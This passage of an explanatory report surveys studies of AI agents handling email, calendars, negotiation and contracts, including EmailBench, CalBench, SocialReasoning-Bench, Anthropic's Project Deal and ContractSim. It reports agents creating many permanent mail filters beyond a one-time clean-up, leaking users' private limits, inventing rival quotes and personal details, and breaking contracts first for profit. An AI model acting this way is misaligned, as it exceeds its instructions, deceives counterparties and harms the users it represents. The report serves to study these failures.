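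The difficulty labels are another warning sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 11.8% of the tasks labelled basic, 42.1% of the intermediate ones and 23.5% of the complex ones. Missing tools and wrong users can't explain the low pass rate on basic tasks, because 16 of the 17 remained after the team removed the tasks with those faults. Either the labels are wrong, or something in the basic tasks or their grading made them hard to pass.

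So the 33.5% is not a good estimate of how often an agent would succeed in a real mailbox, and some of the errors raise it while others lower it. The study does support the narrower conclusion that error-free tool calls are poor evidence of a finished job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 14 of the 39 tasks about finding and analysing messages, even though those tasks mostly avoid the calendar faults.

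### Other tests and newer models

An agent's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues gave six models 44 tasks, with five attempts at each. On OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies, the models completed 0–8% of ordinary tasks without a guide to the services' commands. With a guide and ten working rules, they completed 39–63%, although the team had refined the rules on the same tasks. EmailBench's standard instructions were only 148 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Its agents also had a description of each tool, so fuller instructions would probably help them less.

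Li and colleagues also found that agents' success rate was 23 percentage points lower on tasks that spanned several services than on tasks with one. In tasks designed to tempt agents into harmful actions, the rate of such actions was 10 points higher when several services were involved. No model ever completed a task that required it to read a staff rota, check the calendar for leave, find agreed swaps in Slack and post a new rota. The multi-service tasks may simply have been more complicated, but the result fits the EmailBench pattern.

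Newer models have scored higher, but on tests less specific to email and calendars. *OfficePrism* (2026) tests office operations that stay within one business function. In one set of results, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 82.4% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 78.3% and GPT-5.5 on 67.1%. Under a stricter scoring rule, the figures fell to 61.2%, 55.7% and 51.9%. The GPT-5.5 configuration in EmailBench scored 27.7%, which shows how much scores depend on the tasks, setup and grading. None of these tests includes a model released since September 2026, so the best current agents may do considerably better.

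### Repeating the same office task

EmailBench's single runs can't show whether an agent would do the same thing twice. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 office tasks ten times on each of six models (1,140 runs). The tasks included booking a design review, finding a free hour and emailing people about a clash. The simulated tools always returned the same data for the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model.

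One measure compares the order in which an agent used its tools in each pair of runs. It counts the additions, removals or replacements needed to turn one list of tools into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. If the agent searches, looks up a contact and creates an event in one run, but skips the lookup in another, the pair scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average score was 0.87.

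A second measure compares what the agent typed into each tool. It divides the number of inputs that two runs share by the number of distinct inputs across both. For example, if two runs each create an event with four inputs and differ only in the start time, they share three of five distinct inputs and score 0.6. The average score was 0.69. So agents usually followed the same procedure but often filled in the details differently.

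The agents got 77.1% of runs right. When a model used its tools in a similar order every time (a consistency score of at least 0.90), it was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Yagubyan concludes that differences in the inputs, which did not predict mistakes, are harmless.

This conclusion is too strong for calendar work. An agent might use the same tools in the same order on two runs but book 2 p.m. on one and 3 p.m. on the other, and one of those bookings is wrong. The input measure treats a changed start time the same as a reworded title, so harmless variation can hide the variation that matters. The scoring was also loose in places. For the request "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", any use of the calendar-listing tool counted as correct.

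The more useful finding is that scores were lower on vague requests. On the four scheduling tasks, which mostly specified dates and durations, the scores were 0.91 for the order of tools and 0.77 for the inputs. On four deliberately vague tasks, they fell to 0.79 and 0.52. Vagueness affected the inputs more than changing the model did. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and each group had only four tasks. Still, the owner can make her agent more consistent by naming the people, the dates and the length of the meeting.

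### When every participant has an assistant

If Daniel and the cleaning manager also use agents, no single agent can see all the calendars. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), built at Stanford University, tests this situation. Five assistants each manage a private calendar with 16 time slots. They must schedule five meetings, one after another, each for three of their users. The calendars also contain errands, some of which cannot be moved. In half of the 90 tasks, the penalty for moving an errand is the same for all movable errands, and in the other half it varies.

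For each meeting, the assistants exchange messages, then each writes the meeting into its own calendar. The booking succeeds only if all three choose the same slot and every earlier meeting stays consistent across its participants' calendars. Every task had a solution, and the team used optimisation software that could see every calendar to find the least disruptive schedule.

The seven models completed between 77% and 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and on whether the errands had equal costs. In 43% of cases, at least one of a user's three meetings was never properly booked. In 26.3% of the cases where an assistant booked all three, its user still had more disruption than the best schedule would have caused.

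That last figure overstates the assistants' mistakes, because the best schedule was planned with all five meetings known, while the assistants received them one by one. A simple program without AI is a fairer comparison. Each participant's software sends one organiser the cost of using every slot, and the organiser picks the lowest-cost slot that works for everyone. The program booked every meeting, with an average excess cost of 0.26 when errands had equal costs and 0.32 when they didn't. For the meetings they booked, the models' averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 with equal errand costs and from 0.24 to 1.49 with unequal ones. Most of the models therefore chose reasonable slots, and their main weakness was failing to complete bookings.

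The program succeeds by revealing a lot of information. The language models had less information to use because Zou and colleagues had instructed them to keep exact costs private and to describe difficulties only in words. Another non-AI program, designed to reveal as little as possible, booked fewer than half the meetings.

To measure how much the models disclosed, the team asked each assistant after every meeting how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counted the changes that made those beliefs more accurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the most, equivalent to about 19 slots per game above a fixed allowance when errands had equal costs. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.4 Mini each revealed about five. The true amounts are probably higher, since a separate model that read the same messages found more than twice as much disclosure overall.

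No assistant in these games revealed what an appointment was for. In an earlier series, some games included an assistant that pressed the others for information, and 35 of 36,858 messages gave away personal details such as a medical appointment.

Saying too little can also hurt the user. In CalBench, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its user's costs or constraints in 6.3% of the messages checked, compared with 29.2% for the other models. When errands had different costs, it caused the most unnecessary disruption and split the burden least evenly. A user would want her agent to say that Tuesday is difficult without saying why. CalBench assumes that assistants report their calendars truthfully, so it does not test bargaining over meeting times.

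### What to delegate and what to check

Filing messages into folders needs only light checking, because agents do it fairly well and the owner can move a message back. Agents can also draft replies if the owner reads each one before it goes out. An agent can book an internal meeting when the owner has named the people, day and time, because the request leaves little to guess and a colleague can easily point out a mistake.

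Agents score high on mail filters in EmailBench, but filters need more care than those scores suggest. When Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a one-time inbox clean-up, it created more than 23 permanent filters. A bad filter can hide new messages for months, so the inbox owner should review the filter list after any clean-up.

She should also check answers that depend on searching the mailbox. If the agent reports that the cleaning company never replied about the price, she can't tell from the report whether it missed an email. She can check faster if she asks for links to the messages the agent used, but she may still have to search for one it overlooked.

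An agent needs the owner's approval before it sends invitations to meetings that involve outsiders, several time zones or changes to existing bookings. The owner should see the full email addresses, the date, the time in each person's zone and any meeting that would move. The same applies to accepting or declining invitations when two meetings clash. *PEARL* (2026), a study of calendar assistants, warns that wrong decisions of this kind can cause missed deadlines and damage relationships, and that the errors build up over time.

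Ordinary software can do part of the checking. It can convert time zones, reject double bookings and compare free slots without a language model, as the simple program in CalBench did. The agent then handles only the parts that need language, such as working out which Daniel the owner meant and whether "next week" still suits the cleaning company.

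## Negotiating meeting times and prices

Scheduling becomes a negotiation when people want different times. The cleaning company's manager may want to meet at 8 a.m. on Monday, while the owner of the architecture practice much prefers Thursday afternoon. If the owner's agent accepts Monday, it has booked a valid meeting but served the owner badly. Negotiating the contract price works the same way, except that money is at stake instead of convenience.

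### The range in which both sides gain

A reservation price is the worst price that a buyer or seller would still accept. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a used printer and the seller would take as little as $60. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. The total gain is $40, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. If the buyer's reservation price is b, the seller's is s and they agree on price p, then:

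buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s)

seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

At $98, the buyer gets (100 − 98) / (100 − 60), or 5%, of the gain, and the seller gets 95%. At $80, they split it evenly.

If the most a buyer will pay is less than the least a seller will accept, the right result is no deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a third of them, no price suited both sides. In those cases, buyers accepted a losing price at most 0.4% of the time and sellers at most 2.3%. The instructions gave each agent its price limit and required it to check offers against that limit.

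The owner of the practice never gave her agent a reservation price. Suppose she would pay up to $1,250 a month and the cleaning company would accept $1,050. Renewing at the present $1,200 gives the practice 25% of the $200 between those limits. A price of $1,100 would give it 75% and save $1,200 over the year. The owner will probably never learn the company's lowest price, so she cannot work out her share. Researchers can measure this share because they set both reservation prices.

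### How SocialReasoning-Bench works

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, measures how well an agent represents one person against a counterparty with opposing interests. In the calendar tasks, an assistant manages a user's calendar for one day and receives a meeting request from another agent. The assistant knows the user's preference for each time slot, scored from 0 to 1. The other agent's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the opening request always clashes with something already on the user's calendar.

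In the purchase tasks, a buyer's agent negotiates the price of one product. Each side has a private reservation price, and there is always a range of prices that both would accept. The seller's opening price is always above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer's agent has to bring it down.

The outcome score is the share of the available gain that the agent wins. For purchases, this is the buyer's share defined above. For calendars, the mutually free slot that the user values most scores 1 and the one they value least scores 0. If the free slots are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the user, the middle one scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.57.

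An agent can get a good outcome by luck, for example if the other side proposes a good slot and the agent accepts without checking the calendar. The benchmark therefore also has a process score, which compares each of the agent's decisions with the one a fixed set of rules prescribes at that point. The rules require the agent to gather the relevant information, open with a position that favours the user, and concede only after better options have run out. An agent that matches the rules in six decisions out of ten scores 0.6.

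Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each negotiated for up to ten rounds against a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash, which made the first proposal. Microsoft tested every model with two prompts. The basic prompt described only the model's role and tools, and the "defensive" prompt also told it to consult all available sources and push for the best result for its user.

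### Deals close on poor terms

The agents completed nearly every task. But in the purchase tasks, all four models got almost none of the available gain, which in the printer example means paying close to $100. They did better in the calendar tasks but were still below the midpoint on average.

The defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 on calendar tasks and 0.12 on purchases, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. A gain of 0.12 would save the printer's buyer $4.80 out of a possible $40.

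The process score distinguishes careless bargaining from careful bargaining that still ends in a poor price. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of purchase tasks, scoring below 0.5 on both process and outcome. In roughly 90% of purchase tasks, the other three models bargained carefully but still got a poor price. On calendar tasks, every model combined a good process with a good outcome more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90% of tasks. Because Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 in those tasks, its average across all calendar tasks must have been at least 0.45.

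Agents still made careless mistakes when scheduling meetings. In one case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposed time without checking the user's availability, and booked over another meeting. In another, it began by proposing the user's favourite slot but gave it up early in the negotiation.

Microsoft also tested the agents against counterparties that tried to manipulate them, some with planned pressure tactics and others with odd, improvised stories. In the calendar tasks, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused these requests with any regularity. The other three models' outcome scores fell substantially when they engaged with the manipulative requests. Agents refused more often in the purchase tasks, where their scores were already too low to fall much further. People may be no better at spotting a manipulative meeting request, but an agent that answers every request gives a manipulator unlimited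 attempts.

### How far the test explains the result

Microsoft does not report how people performed on the same tasks, so the near-zero purchase scores do not show that agents bargain worse than their users would. Delegating would lose the owner nothing if people also won only 5% of the gain against this seller, but it would lose them a lot of money if people won half. Microsoft also does not report how well the benchmark's own rules for a careful negotiator would work against the same seller. Three models followed those rules fairly closely and got poor prices, so the rules may be a weak strategy.

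Gemini 3 Flash's results suggest that the set-up favours the seller. When the model negotiated against a copy of itself, the seller won almost everything, even though the buyer had the higher reasoning setting. A difference in general ability can't explain that result. It may be partly because the seller named the first price, and set it above anything the buyer could accept.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same Microsoft research group, supports this reading. It adapted both sets of tasks and measured outcomes on the same scale. GPT-4.1, which had won almost nothing in the original purchase tasks, scored 0.804 in the adapted ones. GPT-5.5, the newest model in either study, scored 0.985, equivalent to buying the $100 printer for about $61. The four GPT models scored between 0.57 and 0.70 on the calendar tasks.

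The adapted study used a different harness and several opponents, so its high scores may partly reflect sellers who conceded easily. Neither set of scores is a fixed measure of how well a model bargains, so to predict how its agent would do against its own suppliers, a firm would need to test it in similar negotiations.

### Why agents give ground

Companies train general-purpose assistants to be helpful, open and agreeable, and Hua and colleagues argue that these habits make them poor negotiators. An assistant may volunteer its user's private limit or treat any agreement as a success. The team looked closely at Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Before further training, the model revealed its reservation price or budget in 62% of its opening messages as a buyer. Its first offer averaged 96% of the most it could pay, which left almost no room to bargain.

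The team then trained the model on simulated purchases, rewarding it according to its share of the gain. Its average opening offer fell to 36% of its reservation price, the leaks almost disappeared, and its score rose from 0.174 to 0.838. In another price-bargaining task, the untrained model had a target of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained version opened at $150, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190.

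Training made the model better at bargaining but also somewhat dishonest. It learned to cite the prices of comparable goods and made some of them up, because the task gave it no such information. A supplier who caught the practice's agent inventing a rival quote would blame the practice.

Skill at one kind of bargaining also did not carry over reliably to another. Training on purchases slightly lowered the small model's calendar score, and training on calendars nearly halved its score in the other price task. Larger models may generalise better, but a good record on prices is weak evidence that an agent will protect its user's time when scheduling meetings.

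A model can bargain hard and still close deals. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, the most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps. It won the largest share of the gain and had the highest rate of agreement. The model that conceded most readily won the lowest share as a buyer and closed the fewest purchases. The tournament compared five models that also differ in many other ways, so it cannot prove that bargaining style caused these results.

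### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of the company's staff rather than the imaginary goods used in simulations. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack without consulting anyone. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods.

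Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, but participants did not know which one until they had completed a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

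In the mixed markets, participants were randomly assigned a stronger or weaker agent, so comparing their results shows the effect of having the stronger one. The table gives Anthropic's estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
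|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These price differences are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. In one starker case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Average prices were $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides used Opus, but those averages cover different items and so overstate the effect. The estimates in the table compare prices for the same item. They could still be somewhat too high, since stronger agents may also have picked better opportunities, as Anthropic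 notes.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could be due to chance, but in so small a group it could also reflect a modest real preference for Opus. The survey therefore suggests that the disadvantage was hard to see, but it doesn't rule out that some people noticed it.

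Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, including one who asked for lowball opening offers. Another participant wanted to seem nice to colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

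This null result is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for a tough agent may also have had different goods or unusual expectations about prices. Anthropic notes that its result seems to conflict with earlier research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects the outcome.

### How weak bargaining can leave users satisfied

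Participants in Project Deal were broadly happy with their agents, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. SocialReasoning-Bench found that agents gave away nearly all of the gain from a purchase. These results are compatible because a user's satisfaction with an agent is different from the share of the gain it secures.

Any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum leaves both sides better off than no deal. The buyer who pays $98 for a printer worth $100 to him cannot know that the seller would have taken $60. In Project Deal, people could compare prices from all four markets, but they did not see the other side's limit. They were also judging more than price. An agent that sells an unwanted bike without needing a single message from its owner saves the owner effort, and many people would give up $20 for that.

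The markets differed too. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money from Anthropic, and no seller was designed to open above the buyer's limit. Most people could both buy and sell, so an agent that conceded too easily in both roles would lose money on some deals but gain on others when the other agent did the same. A firm buying from professional suppliers would not have those gains to offset its losses.

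Users can also be satisfied despite errors other than a bad price. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented details about moving into a new home. Both errors amused the staff, but a supplier might rely on an invented detail.

The practice owner's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the agent negotiated well. If the agent renews the cleaning contract at $1,150, she saves $50 a month and may be delighted. She would judge the agent better by comparing that price with quotes from other cleaning companies.

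### Supply contracts and the cost of delay

Haggling over a single price only divides a gain, but many business negotiations can also change the size of the gain. If the window cleaning that annoys the practice's staff is worth $40 a month to the owner and costs the company $100 to provide, dropping it creates $60 a month for the two sides to share. An agent that discusses only the monthly fee would miss that gain.

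In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a contract of this kind. A buyer and a seller had to agree on the quantity of a product and the total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and an order of the wrong size reduced the profit the two could share. In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations across all models. Liang and Xu compared the results with a rational benchmark from game theory, in which each side draws the right conclusions from the other's offers and neither could do better by changing strategy.

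| | Rounds to agreement | Share of achievable value | Share after cost of delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle group | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Rational benchmark | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | None |

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and found most of the value available to the two sides together. Their main weakness was slowness. The experiment multiplied each side's profit by a fixed factor below 1 for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, an agreement in round three keeps 0.9², or 81%, of its value. With the harshest factor, 0.4, it keeps 16%. The agents took almost three rounds on average, so they kept 66.2% of the achievable value, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

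Liang and Xu describe the cost of delay as a stress test, so the 66.2% does not estimate what a firm would lose in practice. Two agents can exchange an offer and a reply in seconds, but delay costs more when people have to approve each step or a deadline is close. The practice's contract ends on 31 January, so three rounds with a manager who takes a week to answer would use up most of the time left.

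Loss-making deals are a more practical concern. Every agent was instructed to reject any contract that would lose it money, yet at least one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not reason step by step before answering, accounted for most of these. Whichever model a firm uses, a few lines of ordinary software could calculate a contract's expected profit and stop the agent from accepting a loss.

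How the two sides divided the value depended heavily on the provider. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. When the strongest models from different companies met, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the value as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro won 67% as a buyer. Within OpenAI's family, the more capable model got better terms, but across companies a capable model could still do poorly as a seller. The advantage of capability is therefore less consistent than Project Deal makes it appear.

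Prompts could also shift the division. Each agent knew how much both sides would lose by waiting, and the side with less to lose usually won more. The design explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and these delay settings accounted for 90% of that explained portion. The finding still suggests that a concrete instruction, such as how long the agent can hold out, may affect the outcome more than a general request to be tough.

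### Taking the first offer

An agent can also lose money before it starts negotiating, by failing to compare suppliers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, whose own agents answered questions and sent proposals. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, but still took the first contractor's proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first.

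Accepting the first offer does harm only when a later one would have been better. When businesses offer the same thing at the same price, as they did in the team's companion test of whether agents favour the top search result, waiting gains nothing. The clearest sign of harm is that agents often did worse with more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals the agents then accept.

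When the search returned only the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. A harness could therefore help by filtering the options first. It could also hold back every proposal until all the quotes have arrived or a deadline has passed, so that suppliers would gain nothing by answering slightly sooner than their rivals.

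### Giving an agent a limit

The practice owner's agent needs her reservation price to tell a bad offer from an acceptable one, but given the figure, the agent may reveal it to the cleaning company or open too close to it. She could instead give the agent an opening offer and a target, and have software outside the model block any acceptance above her reservation price. This would keep the figure out of the agent's messages, though none of these studies tested this arrangement.

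She also needs a sensible limit on the price. If a rival company would do the same work for $1,120 a month, she has little reason to pay much more, whatever she paid last year. An agent can collect such quotes well before it is fit to use them in bargaining.

A firm limit also caps the cost of weak bargaining, because even an agent that wins none of the gain pays no more than its principal was willing to pay. Weak bargaining hardly matters for a box of printer paper that the owner would happily buy at the listed price. On a monthly cleaning contract with a $200 range, it could cost the practice up to $2,400 a year, which is reason enough for her to read the offers herself.

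## Reviewing, agreeing and carrying out contracts

Suppose the practice's agent has negotiated the cleaning company down to $1,150 a month. The company now sends a contract for the coming year, and the price is only one of its terms. The agent has to find the clauses and risks that matter, propose changes, agree the final terms, and then do what the contract requires for twelve months. An agent can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

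The contract's last page says that it renews for a further year unless the practice gives 60 days' notice. If an agent misses this clause, nothing happens for ten months, whereas somebody notices an unbooked meeting within days because the manager doesn't turn up. The agent's summary looks just like that of a contract with no such clause, so the owner can discover the omission only by reading the contract herself, which is the work she wanted to delegate. By the time the second year's first bill arrives, the notice date has passed and the practice may owe $13,800. A false warning does much less harm, since she can check the clause and move on. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, likewise treat a missed issue as worse than a false flag.

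### Finding clauses and risks

Models do best when somebody tells them what to look for. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a company's documents before a merger and fills in specified items, such as which country's law governs a contract. A human expert compared 41 answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with reference answers, and all 41 matched. The developers ran this test themselves and call the sample too small for a robust estimate. A system that gets 7% of answers wrong would still get 41 in a row right about one time in 20.

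The system attaches a quoted passage to each answer, and ordinary software checks that the passage occurs in the document. This check catches invented quotations but not clauses that the model missed.

Another check is to ask the same question several times, but this misses errors that a model makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 30 contracts and one statement about each, such as whether the recipient may copy confidential information. The models had to decide whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The team asked each question twelve times, varying which other statements the model saw and had to judge. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, answering correctly 86.7% of the time, but it was right all twelve times on only 24 of the 30 contracts. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all twelve times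 on 28 contracts, but that answer was wrong on six of them.

Open-ended review is even harder. For *ContractScrub*, experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing errors that a final read-through should catch, including misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. Models were scored on recall, the share of errors they found, averaged over the types of error. Only one scored above 60%. In later results from Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters, GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 61.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.6%. Thomson Reuters sells legal software and was promoting its own model, so the scores for its rivals' models are more useful than the score for its own.

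Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, scored much lower on reviewing contracts than on drafting them in tests for *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026). For the review task, it read clauses based on official Japanese model contracts and listed the risks to its client, points to negotiate and a revised wording. Its answers covered 47.5% of the points lawyers made in the official commentary. When it wrote whole contracts from a list of agreed terms, it got 97.8% of the items right. Claude Opus 5.5 graded its own answers, so the high drafting score is hard to trust. The low review score is more believable because self-grading is unlikely to make a score too low, but a practising lawyer might also leave out some of the commentary's points.

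### Drafting and proposing changes

A draft can include every agreed term and still be unsafe to sign. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models write 8,956 clauses of 22 kinds. About 59% were ambiguous, risky or possibly unenforceable. Some were fluent but incomplete. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four, capped a supplier's liability at the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and intellectual property infringement. Claude Haiku 4.5 promised "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customer data but set no measurable standard and no duty to report breaches.

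The 59% figure comes from strict grading. Each clause received nine scores and the worst became its grade, so a single weakness could give an otherwise good clause a poor grade. Three language models did the grading, including one of the four being tested, and people reviewed only about a tenth of the clauses. The result is also weak evidence of how larger models would perform.

Editing the other side's draft requires judgement about which points are worth contesting. In RedlineBench, which the AI-data company micro1 built with the legal firm Crosby, lawyers negotiated three simulated software contracts over four turns, marking up the document each time. They also wrote criteria covering their most important decisions. Models then took over individual turns, and three language models judged the resulting edits against the lawyers' criteria.

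| | Criteria met, all turns | Criteria met, first turn | Average length of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 510 characters |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 318 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 518 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 464 characters |
| Lawyers | – | – | 101 characters |

The models did worst on the first turn, when they had a clean document and had to decide what to change. The lawyers also agreed most about what mattered on that turn, so differences of taste can't easily explain the low scores. Once the other side had made edits, the models tended to accept them. They met 80–99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6–50% of those that called for rejecting one. If the cleaning company deleted the practice's right to cancel after poor service, an agent with this tendency might well accept the deletion.

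The lawyers changed a few words at a time, while the models often replaced whole passages, which gives the other side more to read and dispute. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) found a similar problem in older models. GPT-5 rewrote invalid clauses much more heavily than Claude Opus 4.1 did, with no clear legal benefit.

GPT-5.5's score of 50.5% doesn't show how it compares with a lawyer, because micro1 doesn't report a score for a second lawyer judged by the first one's criteria. On later turns, where the lawyers agreed less, a second lawyer might score well below 100%.

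The most recent results come from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, and a task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led 44 models, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but passing only 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and passed 16.3% of the tasks.

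Small error rates compound across criteria, as they do over the steps of a long job. If misses were independent, an agent that met 96.3% of criteria would meet every criterion in a 35-criterion task about 27% of the time. Grading errors compound too. The two judges were older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a judge that wrongly failed 1% of criteria would fail a perfect answer to a 35-criterion task 30% of the time. The 27.1% is therefore probably too low. The tasks also cover litigation and estate planning, not just contracts. Still, the best agents now produce legal work that is mostly right but usually needs some correction, so someone has to review it to find the errors.

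### How ContractSim works

Unlike these tests, the ContractSim simulation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) follows a contract after it is signed. In it, one agent buys meals from another over eleven weeks. Sajja and Zimmermann tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as both buyer and seller.

The agents first negotiate in ordinary English for up to 50 rounds. The customer has $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta dish and one soup in each of five production weeks. The supplier makes these dishes from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. A typical contract sets prices, a delivery schedule and a payment schedule, and they may add other terms. If the agents fail to agree, each keeps the money it started with.

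The contract then runs in alternating payment and production weeks. The customer decides how much to pay, and the supplier decides what to buy and cook. In the most uncertain version, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3, the supplier pays for a full order but may receive as little as half of it, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil. Only the supplier knows about these problems. The agents can't talk or renegotiate after signing.

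The team calculated what each side could expect to gain from a contract if both tried to comply, so that they could judge the contract separately from how well the agents carried it out. A contract is mutually beneficial if both sides could expect to end up better off than with no deal.

### Agreements under uncertainty

The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In all four settings with little or no uncertainty, every pairing of models reached contracts that, on average, benefited both sides. When nothing was uncertain, some contracts could not have been improved for one side without hurting the other. In the two highly uncertain settings, fewer pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average: only three of nine in one, and seven in the other, where the customer valued the meals more and there was more to gain.

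Each pairing negotiated only three times per setting, so the exact counts could easily change. A simple bargaining program that lowered its demands as the deadline approached also found better contracts than the agents did. The comparison favors the program, because Sajja and Zimmermann ran it with many settings and plotted its best results.

The agents did badly partly because they left out contingency clauses, which set out what happens when something goes wrong. The cleaning contract shows why these matter. Suppose the company promises 250 evening visits a year and has a 1% chance of missing any one of them. The chance that it makes every visit is 0.99^250, or 8%, so a contract that simply requires 250 visits will almost certainly be broken. ContractSim recognises four kinds of clause that deal with this:

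- Under a substitution clause, the company may replace a missed visit with something of equal value, such as a carpet clean.
- A payment deduction takes the price of the visit off the next bill.
- With a rollover, the company makes up the visit the following week.
- A termination clause, which game theorists call a grim trigger, ends the arrangement after a breach.

The agents rarely added such clauses unless their instructions encouraged it. Even then, the extra clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil, perhaps because they did not match the risks. The practice's owner would therefore do better to specify the clause she wants than to ask her agent for "protection against problems".

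### Breaking a contract for profit

For the performance stage, Sajja and Zimmermann replaced the agents' own contracts with 180 artificial ones and set each agent against a program with fixed behaviour. One program kept to the contract for as long as the agent did. Against this program, the agents broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

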